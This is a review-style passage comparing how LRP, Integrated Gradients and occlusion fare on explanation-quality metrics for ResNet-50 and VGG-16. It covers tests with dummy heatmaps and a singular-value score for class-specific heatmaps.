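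The fill-in may also contribute, since *Poly-CAM* used blur. With single pixels on ResNet-50, Vandersmissen and Oramas found that IG led by 0.023 when the fill-in was the average colour, and occlusion led by 0.001 when it was blur. That change is small compared with occlusion's lead of 0.14 in *Poly-CAM*, so patch size looks like the more important cause, though no study here varied patch size alone.

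Klein and colleagues built their benchmark, LATEC, because studies that rely on one or a few metrics risk selection bias. They group the metrics by criterion, rank the methods within each group and measure how well the metrics agree. The grouping avoids averaging faithfulness with unrelated properties, but ranks pooled across different types of network can still mislead about ResNet-50. In *DeepFaith*, for example, LRP's average rank on ImageNet was 4.5 for ResNet-50 and 10.2 for a transformer.

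### Testing the metrics themselves

Stassin and colleagues used their three dummy heatmaps to test whether metrics rate worthless explanations poorly. The dummies were random noise, the output of an edge detector, and a blob in the centre of the image. None of them depends on the network, so all three should score badly on faithfulness.

No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummies poorly in every experiment. On ResNet-50, pixel-flipping gave random noise a good rank, which fits Wang and Wang's finding that scattered holes do extra damage. Another faithfulness metric ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

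Metrics for other properties can also give uninformative heatmaps good scores. A heatmap that shows the same blob for every input is perfectly stable, and random noise does well on tests that reward heatmaps for changing when the model's weights change. A good score on one of these metrics is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the heatmap is faithful.

In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025) took one image's heatmaps for all classes and made them the columns of a matrix, scaling each column to add up to 1. They then calculated the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions.

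A large $\sigma_1$ is a sign of noise, because it means that large positive and negative scores nearly cancel. If all the other singular values are close to zero, every class gets practically the same heatmap, which is the failure that Sixt and colleagues found in positive-only LRP rules. The proposed score is low in both cases:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}}{\sigma_1}$$

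An example with two pixels and two classes shows how it works:

| Heatmaps | Class A | Class B | Singular values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 and 0 | 1.00 |
| Clear and different | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Noisy and different | (3, −2) | (−2, 3) | 5 and 1 | 1.02 |

One study tested LRP and IG, but not occlusion, on VGG-16 with 100 images. LRP-gamma scored best on the study's own measure with a gamma of 0.04, but best on pixel-flipping and entropy with a gamma of 0.3. The study describes the heatmaps at 0.3 as clean but less able to distinguish classes. Choosing gamma by pixel-flipping alone may therefore lose information about the class.

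The metrics also ranked LRP and IG differently. LRP beat IG on pixel-flipping (4.81 against 5.03, where lower is better), but IG narrowly beat LRP on the new score (1.26 against 1.24, where higher is better). Maeß and colleagues reported LRP's best result from 11 values of gamma but tested only one version of IG, which gives LRP an advantage. Montavon and Müller, who helped develop LRP, worked on this study.

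The pixel-flipping test stopped after 5% of the image. Samek and colleagues had found that IG lowered the score fastest at this stage. Both groups used VGG-16 and inpainting, but the later study used ordinary IG with ten steps from a black image, so IG's early advantage may depend on the version of IG or on the LRP settings.

### Which orderings hold

LRP's lead over IG on insertion is the most consistent result on these two networks. It appeared in all 12 settings that Vandersmissen and Oramas tried, in *DeepFaith*, and in Otsuki and colleagues' test on ResNet-50. Part of the lead seems to come from LRP's smoother heatmaps. In tests that restored single pixels to a blurred image, blurring the IG heatmaps closed about half the gap on ResNet-50 and two thirds on VGG-16. On deletion, which of the two methods scores better depends on the settings.

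LRP usually beats occlusion too, but less consistently. Occlusion with large patches beat LRP on insertion in *DeepFaith*, and PredDiff, a closely related method, almost matched LRP in the combined test by Blücher and colleagues.

IG consistently beats occlusion on deletion when the fill-in is a plain colour, noise or blur. Under ROAD, occlusion beat IG on both networks, and PredDiff also beat IG when Blücher and colleagues used a diffusion model for the fill-in. On insertion, whether IG or occlusion scores higher depends on the patch size and fill-in. In the pointing game, no two of the three methods rank in a consistent order.
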